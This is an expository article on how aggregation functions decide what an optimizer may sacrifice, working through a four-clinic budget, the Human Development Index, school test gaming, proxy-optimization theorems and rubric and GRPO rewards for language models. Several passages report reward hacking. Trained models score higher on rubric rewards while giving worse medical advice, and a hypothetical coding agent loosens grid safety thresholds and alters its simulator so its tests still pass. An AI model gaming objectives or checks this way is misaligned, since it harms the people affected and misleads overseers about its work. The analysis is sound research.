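# Choosing an Aggregation Function: What Sums, Means, Minima, Quantiles and Constraints Let an Optimizer Sacrifice

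## How an objective decides what may be sacrificed

An aggregation function combines several numbers into one. International agencies use these functions to rank countries on health, schooling and income together, governments use them to judge hospitals and schools, and AI developers use them to turn a checklist of criteria into the single reward on which they train a language model. Each input is called a component, such as one person's welfare, one school's test results or a judge's verdict on one criterion. People report the output and try to raise it.

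An optimizer is whatever raises the objective's value. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Planning algorithms and the learning algorithms that train neural networks both meet this definition. A looser sense also includes a manager who moves staff between wards, or a ministry that rewrites its funding formula. The looser sense is more useful for choosing an aggregation function, because the objective ranks outcomes in the same order whoever or whatever does the searching.

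A crude average can do more damage as a target than in an annual report, because an optimizer tends to find the easy ways to raise it, including ways that make some components much worse. The aggregation function largely determines which components those are.

### Four clinics and one budget

Suppose a health authority runs four clinics and scores each from 0 to 100 on how well its patients fare. Raising the score by a point costs more at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker or live further away.

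| Clinic | Present score | Units of resource per point | Units in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| B | 48 | 2 | 96 |
| C | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| D | 60 | 1 | 60 |

The present scores use 396 units. At each clinic, raising the score needs a constant number of units per point from 0 to 100. Now 40 more units arrive, and an optimizer may reallocate all 436.

The new units can be allocated without lowering any clinic's score. Raising every clinic by one point takes 9 units, so the new units could raise all four scores by about 4.4 points. They could also raise D alone by 40 points, to the top of the scale, and leave the other three unchanged. The first option is better for A, B and C, and the second is far better for D. A committee could leave the choice undecided, but an optimizer needs a ranking. The aggregation function supplies one for every pair of allocations, including pairs its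 designer never considered. Because the old 396 units can also be reallocated, some of those allocations put a clinic below its present score.

### The exchange rate

Write F for the aggregate and xᵢ for the score of component i. Let component i change by a small amount dxᵢ and component j by dxⱼ, while everything else stays put. The aggregate then changes by

dF = (∂F/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ + (∂F/∂xⱼ) dxⱼ.

Setting dF to zero gives the loss in j that exactly cancels a unit gain in i:

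exchange rate = −dxⱼ/dxᵢ = (∂F/∂xᵢ) / (∂F/∂xⱼ).

The exchange rate between two components is the ratio of the aggregate's partial derivatives. It is how much of one component can be given up for a unit gain in the other without lowering the aggregate. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. Decision analysts speak of value trade-offs, which Keeney (2002) defines in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as how much an organization must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another.

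Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the same ratio for indexes that rank countries, and show that under a weighted sum it equals the ratio of the two weights. If F = 2x₁ + x₂, a one-point gain in the first component offsets a two-point loss in the second, whether the second is at 90 or 5. Under most other rules, the ratio changes with the scores. Some rules, such as the minimum or a count of passes, have corners or jumps where no derivative exists. At those points, one computes the aggregate before and after the change instead.

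A rule is compensatory if a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another. Every weighted sum with positive weights is compensatory without limit. Munda and Nardo point out that in a sustainability index of this form, enough economic growth can offset any amount of environmental destruction. The same is true of rewards used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", so strong work on optional criteria can hide a failure on an essential one. Summing or averaging the scores is still the default way to build such a reward, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

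Even a good objective involves trade-offs. A designer who forbids any loss at clinic A, however large the gain elsewhere, has also set an exchange rate of zero, and the other clinics forgo gains as a result. Any rule that ranks all the allocations implies some set of exchange rates, but a designer can examine those rates before adopting the rule.

### Losses that pay and losses that cost nothing

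A transfer raises one component and lowers another. The exchange rate is the loss the rule permits per point gained, while costs determine the actual loss. If a point costs cᵢ units at clinic i and cⱼ at clinic j, then under a fixed budget, raising i by one point lowers j by cᵢ/cⱼ points. Raising A by one point lowers D by four, so raising D by one point lowers A by only a quarter of a point.

If the exchange rate (the permitted loss) exceeds cᵢ/cⱼ (the actual loss), the transfer raises the aggregate, so the rule in effect rewards the loss at j. If the two are equal, the rule is indifferent to the loss, and if the exchange rate is lower, the rule penalizes it. The plain sum, under which every exchange rate is 1, rewards small transfers from A to D and penalizes transfers from D to A. It is indifferent to transfers between B and C, which move points one for one. Moving six points from C to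 B, for example, would leave both at 54 and the sum unchanged.

If a component does not enter the aggregate, its partial derivative is zero, and damage to it, however large, does not by itself worsen the objective. If the damage frees a resource that can improve the components that do enter, the optimizer has a reason to cause it.

Some money is usually lost when income is transferred, which economists compare to carrying water in a leaky bucket. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) describes a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun about how much leakage to accept. He imagined one family with an income of 45,000 dollars and four families with 5,000 each. A tax of 4,000 dollars on the rich family would bring each poor family 1,000 if nothing were lost. Okun would accept a loss of up to 60 percent, which leaves each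 poor family 400 dollars, or 1,600 in total. He would therefore give up as much as 2.50 dollars of the rich family's income for one dollar of the poor families'. By the same reckoning, a transfer from D to A loses three quarters of its points, so a rule that protects A has to tolerate a good deal of leakage. A transfer from A to D multiplies the points by four.

An objective's indifference to a transfer is easy to miss because its value does not change. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, gave an early example. Statisticians sometimes measured inequality by the average distance of incomes from the mean. Dalton observed that this measure stays the same if the state taxes people just above the mean to buy extra comforts for millionaires, provided that the tax pushes nobody below the mean. Such measures violate Dalton's principle of transfers, which says that a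 transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as it is not so large that it more than reverses their positions. The principle concerns measures of inequality, and an objective need not obey it, but any objective can be tested the same way, by computing the aggregate before and after a transfer to see whether it rises, falls or stays the same.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a very similar test on a rubric reward for medical advice. In a rubric reward, an AI judge checks a model's answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete medical item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation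 subtracted 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. The reward therefore barely changed in response to either kind of harm, and an answer that dropped the key advice but named an extra item scored higher than the original.

The researchers then rebuilt the reward so that a group of criteria counts only when all of them hold, and gave each group a clause that voids it if the answer does something harmful. Under that version, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Most of the change came from the new clauses, because an aggregation function can penalize a harm only if some component measures it. Grouping the original criteria without the clauses made the test lower the score by only 1.4 points.

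### Trade-offs nobody chose

A hidden trade-off is a loss in one component that the aggregate permits but its designer did not intend or cannot see in the reported number. The best-documented case may be the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated the trade-offs between these components after the index was redesigned in 2010. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, a year of life expectancy was worth 51 cents of annual income per person. A policy that shortened the average life by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, a year of life expectancy was worth about $9,000.

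It seems unlikely that anyone set out to value lives this way. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion notes that the annual reports behind the index had never explicitly discussed its exchange rates, and he suspects that its builders had not adequately considered which ones were acceptable. He adds that most users would probably not realize that the redesign had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones.

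Francisco Rodriguez, defending the index, objected that its trade-offs were beside the point and that calculating them was "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez had also faulted the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which is a complaint about these same rates. Rodriguez's position has some appeal if nobody tries to raise the index, but much less if the index influences policymakers, and the United Nations' own development agency has documented that it does.

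Language models that design molecules have the same problem. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses the term "implicit sacrifice" for a model that maximizes one easy property while completely violating another, and attributes this to averaging the properties into a single reward.

### Redistribution gaming

Designers sometimes want transfers, as when a health authority deliberately takes points from D and gives them to A. Redistribution gaming occurs when the designer wanted real improvement, but the optimizer raises or maintains the aggregate by moving benefit or harm among components. This requires no bad faith, so a training algorithm can do it.

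*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a clear example with a medical reward. Under a weighted sum, two criteria of equal weight add the same reward however hard each is to satisfy. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care might add as much as a reminder to drink water, but the reminder is very easy for a pretrained model, while the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have. The reminder corresponds to clinic D and the decision to clinic A. After Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on this kind of reward, its score on detailed medical rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that were kept out of training and test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient.

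An AI judge, not a clinician, produced both scores. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, though both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. The untrained model's cautious answers failed most of the detailed criteria, so one could reasonably give up some of its good judgment for fuller answers. Even the researchers' rebuilt reward did so, reaching 35.0 on the rubrics and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. But the weighted sum gave up more than half of the physicians' score for five and a half points of coverage, and the coverage score, which developers usually report, reflected only the gain.

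Real clinics have done something similar. England's National Health Service requires hospitals to report whether patients start treatment within 18 weeks of referral, but at the time of an investigation into delayed eye care, it had no comparable mandatory target for follow-up appointments. In HSSIB's *Lack of timely monitoring of patients with glaucoma*, national safety investigators concluded that the target had led hospitals to prioritize new patients over those already under care. One consultant told them, "If it's not a target, no-one cares much". Prioritizing new patients is close to the reverse of medical need in eye clinics, because follow-up patients are eight to nine times more likely than new ones to have a sight-threatening condition that needs long-term monitoring and treatment.

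Giving a follow-up patient's slot to a new patient could therefore improve the reported figure while raising the follow-up patient's risk of blindness. The investigators began with a 34-year-old woman whose appointments slipped by a total of 11 months and who became severely sight impaired. It is hard to say how much the target caused such delays, because the evidence on priorities comes largely from interviews and the clinics had too little capacity for everyone. Hospitals also earned less for a follow-up than for a first appointment, which gave them another reason to favour new patients.

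### The candidate rules

The health authority could give its optimizer any of a number of objectives. Several come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one ranking, in which the sum and the minimum stand for utilitarian and maximin ethics. Machine learning has borrowed them: *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of welfare functions, the worst-case rule among them, to combine several rewards for a language model. For the four clinics the main candidates are these:

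- The sum adds the four scores, and the mean, which divides that total by four, puts the allocations in the same order.
- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight before adding.
- A threshold count is the number of clinics that reach a set pass mark.
- A quantile objective looks only at the score at a given rank, such as the median.
- Maximin ranks allocations by their lowest score.
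- Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on.
- A power mean is an average with one adjustable parameter, p, which runs from the arithmetic mean at p = 1 through the geometric mean at p = 0 towards the minimum as p falls without limit.
- A floor is a constraint that no clinic, or no average over several clinics, may fall below a set level, and it needs some other rule to choose among the allocations that satisfy it.

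## Deciding what is counted, in what units, and whether to use a sum or a mean

Before the health authority can choose among these rules, it has to decide which clinics to score, what a point means at each one, and whether the list of clinics can change. An optimizer can exploit each of these decisions, but people often treat them as clerical and make them early, sometimes before anyone plans to optimize the result.

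### What happens to things nobody counted

Suppose the authority forgets clinic D and asks for the highest total at A, B and C. The 60 units in use at D now add nothing to the objective, so the optimizer moves them and D falls from 60 to 0. It uses 400 units to bring B and C to 100, and the remaining 36 keep A at 9. A loses 21 points because each point there takes many units. The objective includes that loss but not the loss at D, where each point takes the fewest units.

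Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). A person's utility, U(s), is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The person gives a robot a proxy that strictly increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The robot then moves the world through feasible states, and the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

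Their Theorem 1 concerns the case where the world settles at some state s*. Every attribute that the proxy ignores is then at its lowest possible value. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an ignored attribute k is above its lower bound at s*.
2. Lower k slightly. Cost strictly increases with k, so the new state costs less than s* and leaves some resources spare.
3. Spend them on a counted attribute j. Because cost is continuous, a small enough increase in j keeps the state feasible.
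4. The proxy ignores the fall in k and increases with j, so the new state has a higher proxy value than s*. But the robot was supposed to have reached the highest value at s*, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The proof holds however the optimizer works and however much the person values k, but it requires a cost function in which lowering an attribute always frees something the optimizer can use. That assumption seems right for clinics that compete for staff. It is less plausible for staff morale, since exhausted nurses may treat fewer patients, in which case keeping morale up would help the optimizer even if nobody scored it.

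### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone.

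The example specifies only that diversity and well-being start high. The table assumes starting values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, and a system that uses up spare attention before it cuts anything. The lower bounds are 0 because this cost function increases with an attribute only above 0.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
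| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| No spare attention left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| True utility at its peak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises by 2 points and then falls by almost 6. The last step has the worst trade-off, removing the final two points of diversity and well-being while adding only 0.14 to the proxy. Someone who watched only the proxy would see its gains slow and might reasonably conclude that little more was happening.

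### When full optimization is sure to do harm

Driving the ignored attributes to their minimum can be acceptable if that minimum is tolerable and the gains elsewhere are large. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Optimization is u-costly if maximizing the proxy guarantees that true utility ends up at or below u. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning that it contains its boundary and is bounded. This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every ignored attribute k, optimization is u-costly whenever k's lower bound is low enough.

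The argument in one direction extends the proof of Theorem 1. If the set is compact, some state has the highest proxy value among those worth at least u. From that state, the robot can lower k and raise a counted attribute, provided that k can go that low. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u, so the robot must end up in a state worth less than u.

Loosely, the condition requires that every trade-off eventually does more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost. When utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, the condition holds if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and marginal costs stay above some positive minimum. The four clinics fail the condition if the authority cares about their total, because without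 limits on the scores, it could raise the total forever by giving up one point at A for every four gained at D.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the condition. First, the theorem predicts harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. If the recommender started with all four attributes at 3, for a true utility of 12, maximizing the proxy would raise that to 14.1. Forgetting clinic D also raises the total over all four clinics, from 198 to 209, though the 40 extra units contribute to the gain. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, but proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

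Neth suggests another condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some ignored attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimization ends in a worse state than it started in. The example in the table meets the condition, because the system starts with a true utility of 18 and no feasible state without well-being has one above 17.3. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, whereas compactness depends on the numbers assigned to them.

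Actual Balance is probably the more useful condition for a designer, who can ask, for each thing left out of the objective, whether losing all of it would be worse than the status quo, whatever the gains elsewhere. If so, nobody should optimize that objective to the end. But both conditions concern the end of a long process, as Neth acknowledges, and neither indicates how soon the harm begins.

### Choosing what to count

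If the designers can count only a few attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend those with the highest sensitivity in the present state. They prove that if the optimizer wastes nothing, small enough gains in such a proxy are also gains in true utility. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so revenue and engagement quality start at 1/6 and the other two attributes at 1/12. By this rule, the designers were right at first to count revenue and engagement quality. All four sensitivities are equal at the peak, and beyond it the two ignored attributes have higher sensitivities than the two counted ones. This is a reason to revise a proxy as optimization proceeds.

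As Neth observes, computing sensitivities requires measurements of true utility, and people mostly use proxies because they cannot measure it. A cruder method is to list what the optimizer could take resources from and include in the proxy the items whose loss would matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimizer that must hold every ignored attribute at its present level. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to be able to identify and monitor the ignored attributes.

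Counting everything imperfectly may also be unsafe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designers could patch either fault once they knew about it, but there may be far too many possible faults to list in advance.

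Their main theorem makes this precise by asking how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain. If a highly capable agent maximizes the objective and still performs acceptably on average, then

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ W).

V is the lowest acceptable performance, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. W is close to what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective (the mean plus half a standard deviation). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much two coins differ when one lands heads with probability V and the other with probability W. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

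This bound depends heavily on the inputs. If V is 0.5, W is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitively large figures by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer needs millions or billions of safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays just as large if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. That condition seems too pessimistic for a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt", because an agent can nearly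 always reach at least one outcome in it. The theorem is evidence that capable optimizers make errors in an objective more harmful, but it is weaker evidence that a safe objective is out of reach.

The same paper also shows that no matter how little information the objective contains, optimizing some version of it gently enough is better than doing nothing, provided that the policies available to an uninformed agent are not all equally good. This result fits the recommender example well.

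### Equal weights and unequal influence

Once the components have been chosen, they need to be in comparable units. If the authority scored clinic A out of 10 and the others out of 100, an unweighted sum would give A a tenth of the influence it was meant to have. A similar problem is harder to notice when every component is nominally on the same scale but the measuring instrument spreads some of them more widely than others.

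*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* examines this problem in rubric rewards. The judge's score for each criterion is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to "no", so a confident judge produces large numbers and a hesitant one small numbers. Let Yₖ be 1 if an answer truly satisfies criterion k and 0 if not. The judge's score can then be written as

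Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ.

The baseline aₖ is the average score of answers that fail the criterion, and εₖ is noise. The reward gain Δₖ is the average score of answers that satisfy the criterion minus aₖ. If the reward is the plain average over K criteria, satisfying criterion k adds Δₖ/K to it. If the designer assigns weights, the effective weight is the assigned weight times Δₖ.

The gains vary considerably in practice. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged answers in a public data set called PointRubric, the gains had a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the mean therefore counted roughly two and a half times as much as a criterion with a gain one standard deviation below it.

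Unequal gains can reverse a ranking. Take three criteria with gains of 30, 10 and 10. An answer that satisfies only the two criteria with small gains earns 20 points, while one that satisfies only the criterion with the large gain earns 30. The researchers split the reward difference between any two answers into three parts: the difference if all gains equalled their average, the effect of the unequal gains, and noise. In this example, after dividing by the three criteria, equal gains would put the first answer ahead by 5.6, but the unequal gains subtract 8.9 and leave it behind by 3.3. On PointRubric, the judge's scores correctly ranked 99.00 percent of pairs in which the unequal gains favoured the better answer and 86.44 percent of pairs in which they favoured the worse one.

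The rankings got worse when the researchers tried to correct the scores by subtracting aₖ from each one and dividing by Δₖ, which makes failing answers average 0 and satisfying answers average 1 on every criterion. They used the true labels to do this, which a designer would not normally have. The share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.30 to 70.26 percent on PointRubric and from 14.87 to 12.39 percent on a second data set.

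The division causes at least part of the problem, because it also rescales the noise. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and noise of about 5, and another has a gain of 2 and noise of about 2. In the raw scores, the second criterion has almost no influence, which is good because the judge can barely assess it. The division gives it full influence even though its noise is as large as its gain, while the first criterion's noise is only a quarter of its gain. A small gain may mean that the judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones on that criterion, in which case increasing its influence mostly amplifies the judge's errors.

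Limiting extreme scores worked better than equalizing the gains. The researchers estimated a typical low and a typical high score in each group of answers and moved any score outside that range to the nearer end. This capped how much each criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers. On PointRubric, it raised the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.30 percent with raw scores to 77.22 percent. Using a stronger model as the judge raised the raw-score result further, to 84.89 percent. The data set's official importance weights were no substitute for either change, since they lowered accuracy in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two.

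In all these figures, the better answer is the one that satisfies more criteria, so they show whether a reward recovers that count but not whether the criteria deserve equal weight.

### When the list of components can change

The sum and the mean rank options for the four clinics the same way while the list of clinics is fixed, but can rank them differently once someone can add or remove a clinic. Removing a clinic with score x from a group of n with mean m changes the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1) and the sum by −x.

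The four clinics have a total score of 198 and a mean of 49.5. If the authority strikes clinic A from the register, the mean rises by 6.5 points to 56, but no patient is better off. Raising the mean that much with all four clinics still on the register would take 26 extra points, which would require 104 units at A. Striking A lowers the total from 198 to 168, so an authority that reported the total would have no reason to hide A.

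There is good evidence that schools respond to this incentive. Florida introduced a new statewide test in 1996, and pupils classified as disabled did not count towards their school's aggregate scores. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed individual pupils in six large counties and found that schools became significantly more likely to reclassify poor and previously low-scoring children as disabled. Some of these children may have had real disabilities that the new test revealed, but the effect was concentrated in low-income schools close to a failing grade, which had the most to gain from gaming the scores.

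Something similar happened in Texas in the 1990s. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, compared changes in test exemptions between groups of pupils in the same school, and between schools with different incentives, and found a "moderate degree of strategic behavior". Deming (2016) describes Texas schools exempting pupils through special education and even encouraging some to drop out. When a pupil leaves school for this reason, the school's average goes up even though the pupil is worse off.

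Later, Florida began to offer vouchers to pupils in schools that repeatedly failed, and Chakrabarti and Schwartz found that failing schools then placed more pupils in categories that did not count towards the grade. A separate programme gave vouchers to pupils in special education. This discouraged schools from moving pupils into that category, because they risked losing both the pupils and the money.

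A more direct remedy is to fix the list of pupils before the incentive takes effect and give every missing pupil an explicit score. If each absent pupil counts as zero, the mean becomes the total divided by a constant, and removing a weak pupil no longer raises it. But schools then look worse for enrolling children who cannot reasonably sit the test. Cullen and Reback see a tension between allowing for differences among pupils and preventing manipulation.

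Sums have their own weakness because they reward adding members. Opening a fifth clinic with a score of 10 would raise the total to 208 while lowering the mean to 41.6. Splitting clinic D into two clinics on paper, each with a score of 60, would add 60 points without any real improvement. The total also depends on where zero lies. If the authority subtracted 50 from every score, clinic A would score −20, and removing it from the list would raise the total. If the list were fixed, the same subtraction would not change the ranking of allocations.

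The choice between a sum and a mean has long divided population ethics, where total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. The total view ranks 81 million people with welfare of 1, lives barely worth living, above one million people with welfare of 80. Derek Parfit named this implication the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids it but ranks a single person at 81 above a million people at 80. If everyone alive had a terrible life worth −100, creating more people with lives worth −90 would also count as an improvement on the average view. The two views always agree when the population is fixed, but a designer who uses a mean when it changes has sided with the average view, perhaps without noticing.

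### The length of an answer as a denominator

The same problem appeared in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models to reason. A model writes several answers to a question, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely in right answers, which have positive advantages, and less likely in wrong answers, which have negative ones. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over answers, so each token in an answer with T tokens and advantage A gets a weight proportional to A/T.

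Suppose a model gives four answers to one question, two right ones of 500 tokens each and two wrong ones of 200 and 2,000 tokens. The right answers each have an advantage of +1, and the wrong ones −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.005 in the short wrong answer and −0.0005 in the long one, so training discourages each token in the long one a tenth as strongly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and predicted that it would favour shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. The paper argues that dividing by length may account for part of the growth in such models' answers, which many people had taken as a sign of emerging reasoning ability.

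To test this, the researchers replaced the answer's length with a constant and removed the division by the standard deviation. They trained a small model on competition mathematics with both ordinary GRPO and this modified version, which they called Dr. GRPO. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after improvements in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter, while maintaining reasoning performance.

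The researchers also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked. PPO is an older training method whose published formula does not include this division. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text fills a context of fixed length and the denominator is therefore constant. If so, the mean was harmless in pretraining but became biased when the number of components began to vary.

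Later papers support the mechanism but differ on how large its effect is. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small model trained with per-answer averaging gave much longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. *R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect on 100 grade-school problems, where wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens between an early and a later stage of GRPO training, while right answers stayed at about 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, and as more serious in GSPO, a variant that weights each answer as a whole.

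A popular alternative pools all the tokens in the group and divides by their total number, but this creates a different bias. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that it weights right and wrong answers by their average lengths. In the example, the wrong answers average 1,100 tokens and the right ones 500, so the push away from wrong answers has 2.2 times the weight of the push towards right ones. Dividing by a constant instead gives the same ratio.

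Huang and colleagues propose averaging over tokens separately within the right answers and within the wrong ones, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers in each. In one of their experiments, this gave a final accuracy of 47.0 percent, against 44.8 for GRPO's averaging and 43.6 for pooling. But with a different model and data set, pooling reached the highest peak accuracy, 35.4 percent against 34.2 for their method.

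GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is a choice of units and resembles the failed attempt to equalize reward gains. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is right, it is 0.24, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore gain influence. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both divisions reduces these biases but makes training updates noisier.

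## Adding the parts with fixed weights

Once the health authority has settled which clinics to include and what units to use, the simplest rule is a weighted sum. The ratio of two clinics' weights then determines how many points gained at one make up for a point lost at the other, whatever their scores. People usually choose weights with the present scores in mind, and a weight that seems fair to a clinic scoring 30 may seem unfair once the optimizer has lowered its score to 3.

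### Solving the four-clinic example

To maximize a weighted sum, the optimizer ranks the clinics by how much a unit of resource adds to the objective at each, which is the clinic's weight divided by the units needed to raise it one point. It raises the highest-ranked clinic to 100, moves on to the next, and stops when the 436 units run out.

Under the plain sum, where every weight is 1, a unit adds one point at D, half a point at B or C, and a quarter of a point at A. The optimizer puts 100 units into D, which brings it to 100, and none into A. The other 336 units add 168 points at B and C, in any split that keeps both within the scale. The total rises from 198 to 268. Cutting A from 30 to zero accounts for 30 of those 70 extra points, because the 120 units that kept it at 30 add 60 points at B or C.

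The obvious remedy is to give A more weight.

| Weight on A | A | B and C together | D | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sum) | 0 | 168 | 100 | 268 |
| 1.99 | 0 | 168 | 100 | 268 |
| 2.01 | 84 | 0 | 100 | 184 |
| 4.01 | 100 | 0 | 36 | 136 |

The extra weight has no effect until it reaches 2, where a unit adds as much at A as at B or C. Just above 2, the optimizer moves all 336 of B and C's units to A. Above 4, a unit also adds more at A than at D.

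Suppose the authority thinks A should score about 40. No weight reliably produces that score. At a weight of exactly 2, an allocation with A at 40, B and C sharing 88 points and D at 100 ties for first place with allocations that put A at 0 and at 84, so the optimizer could return any of them. Changing the other weights does not help. Ties aside, a weighted sum here leaves at most one clinic strictly between 0 and 100, so A can end only at 0, 9, 34, 59, 84 or 100. Getting A to 34 takes weights that put D at 100, one of B and C at 100, and the other at 0.

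An official could not detect this jump by watching the objective's value. Raising A's weight from 1.99 to 2.01 would increase the weighted total by less than one point, but two clinics would lose everything.

### Why the optimizer goes to extremes

Economists call an outcome like this a corner solution because the optimizer ends at a limit of what is possible. Fixed weights keep the exchange rate constant as a transfer proceeds. If the actual loss per point gained is also constant, a transfer that is worth making once is worth repeating until one of the clinics reaches 0 or 100.

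*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a smaller example. A robot can move left or right but does not know which of two squares earns the reward. It gives the left square a probability of 50.1 percent and the right square 49.9 percent. If it maximizes the probability-weighted sum, it goes left and stays there forever, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

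Armstrong argues that this is less foolish than it looks. A robot that alternated between the squares would waste turns crossing the middle. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have agreed to the policy before knowing which square would turn out more likely. The economist John Harsanyi similarly defended the utilitarian sum by asking what people would choose if they didn't know whose position they would occupy.

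The argument assumes that each side is equally likely to lose and that the two squares are equally easy to reach. Clinic A meets neither condition, because its points have always taken the most resources to gain, and everyone knew that before choosing the rule. Armstrong makes the same qualification, that if the reward people really want is hard to optimize, an optimizer will divert its resources to easier ones.

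Armstrong then changes the example so that each further turn on a square earns slightly less than the one before. If the robot also discounts later rewards, the best policy visits both squares again and again, as long as neither probability is zero. The returns are still almost linear, but even this slight decrease keeps the robot from settling on one square permanently. Armstrong suspects that people fear extreme outcomes partly because their own values have diminishing returns that the stated objective leaves out. For example, twice as much friendship with no fun would be worse than the ordinary amount of each.

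### When a sum gives balanced results

Diminishing returns can also arise because each additional point takes more units than the last, and the designer then gets a balanced result without changing the objective. Suppose that a score of x at clinic i takes cᵢx²/100 units, where cᵢ is the number of units each point took before. A score of 100 still takes as many units as before. Given 436 units, maximizing the plain sum puts D at 100, B and C at 82 each and A at 41.

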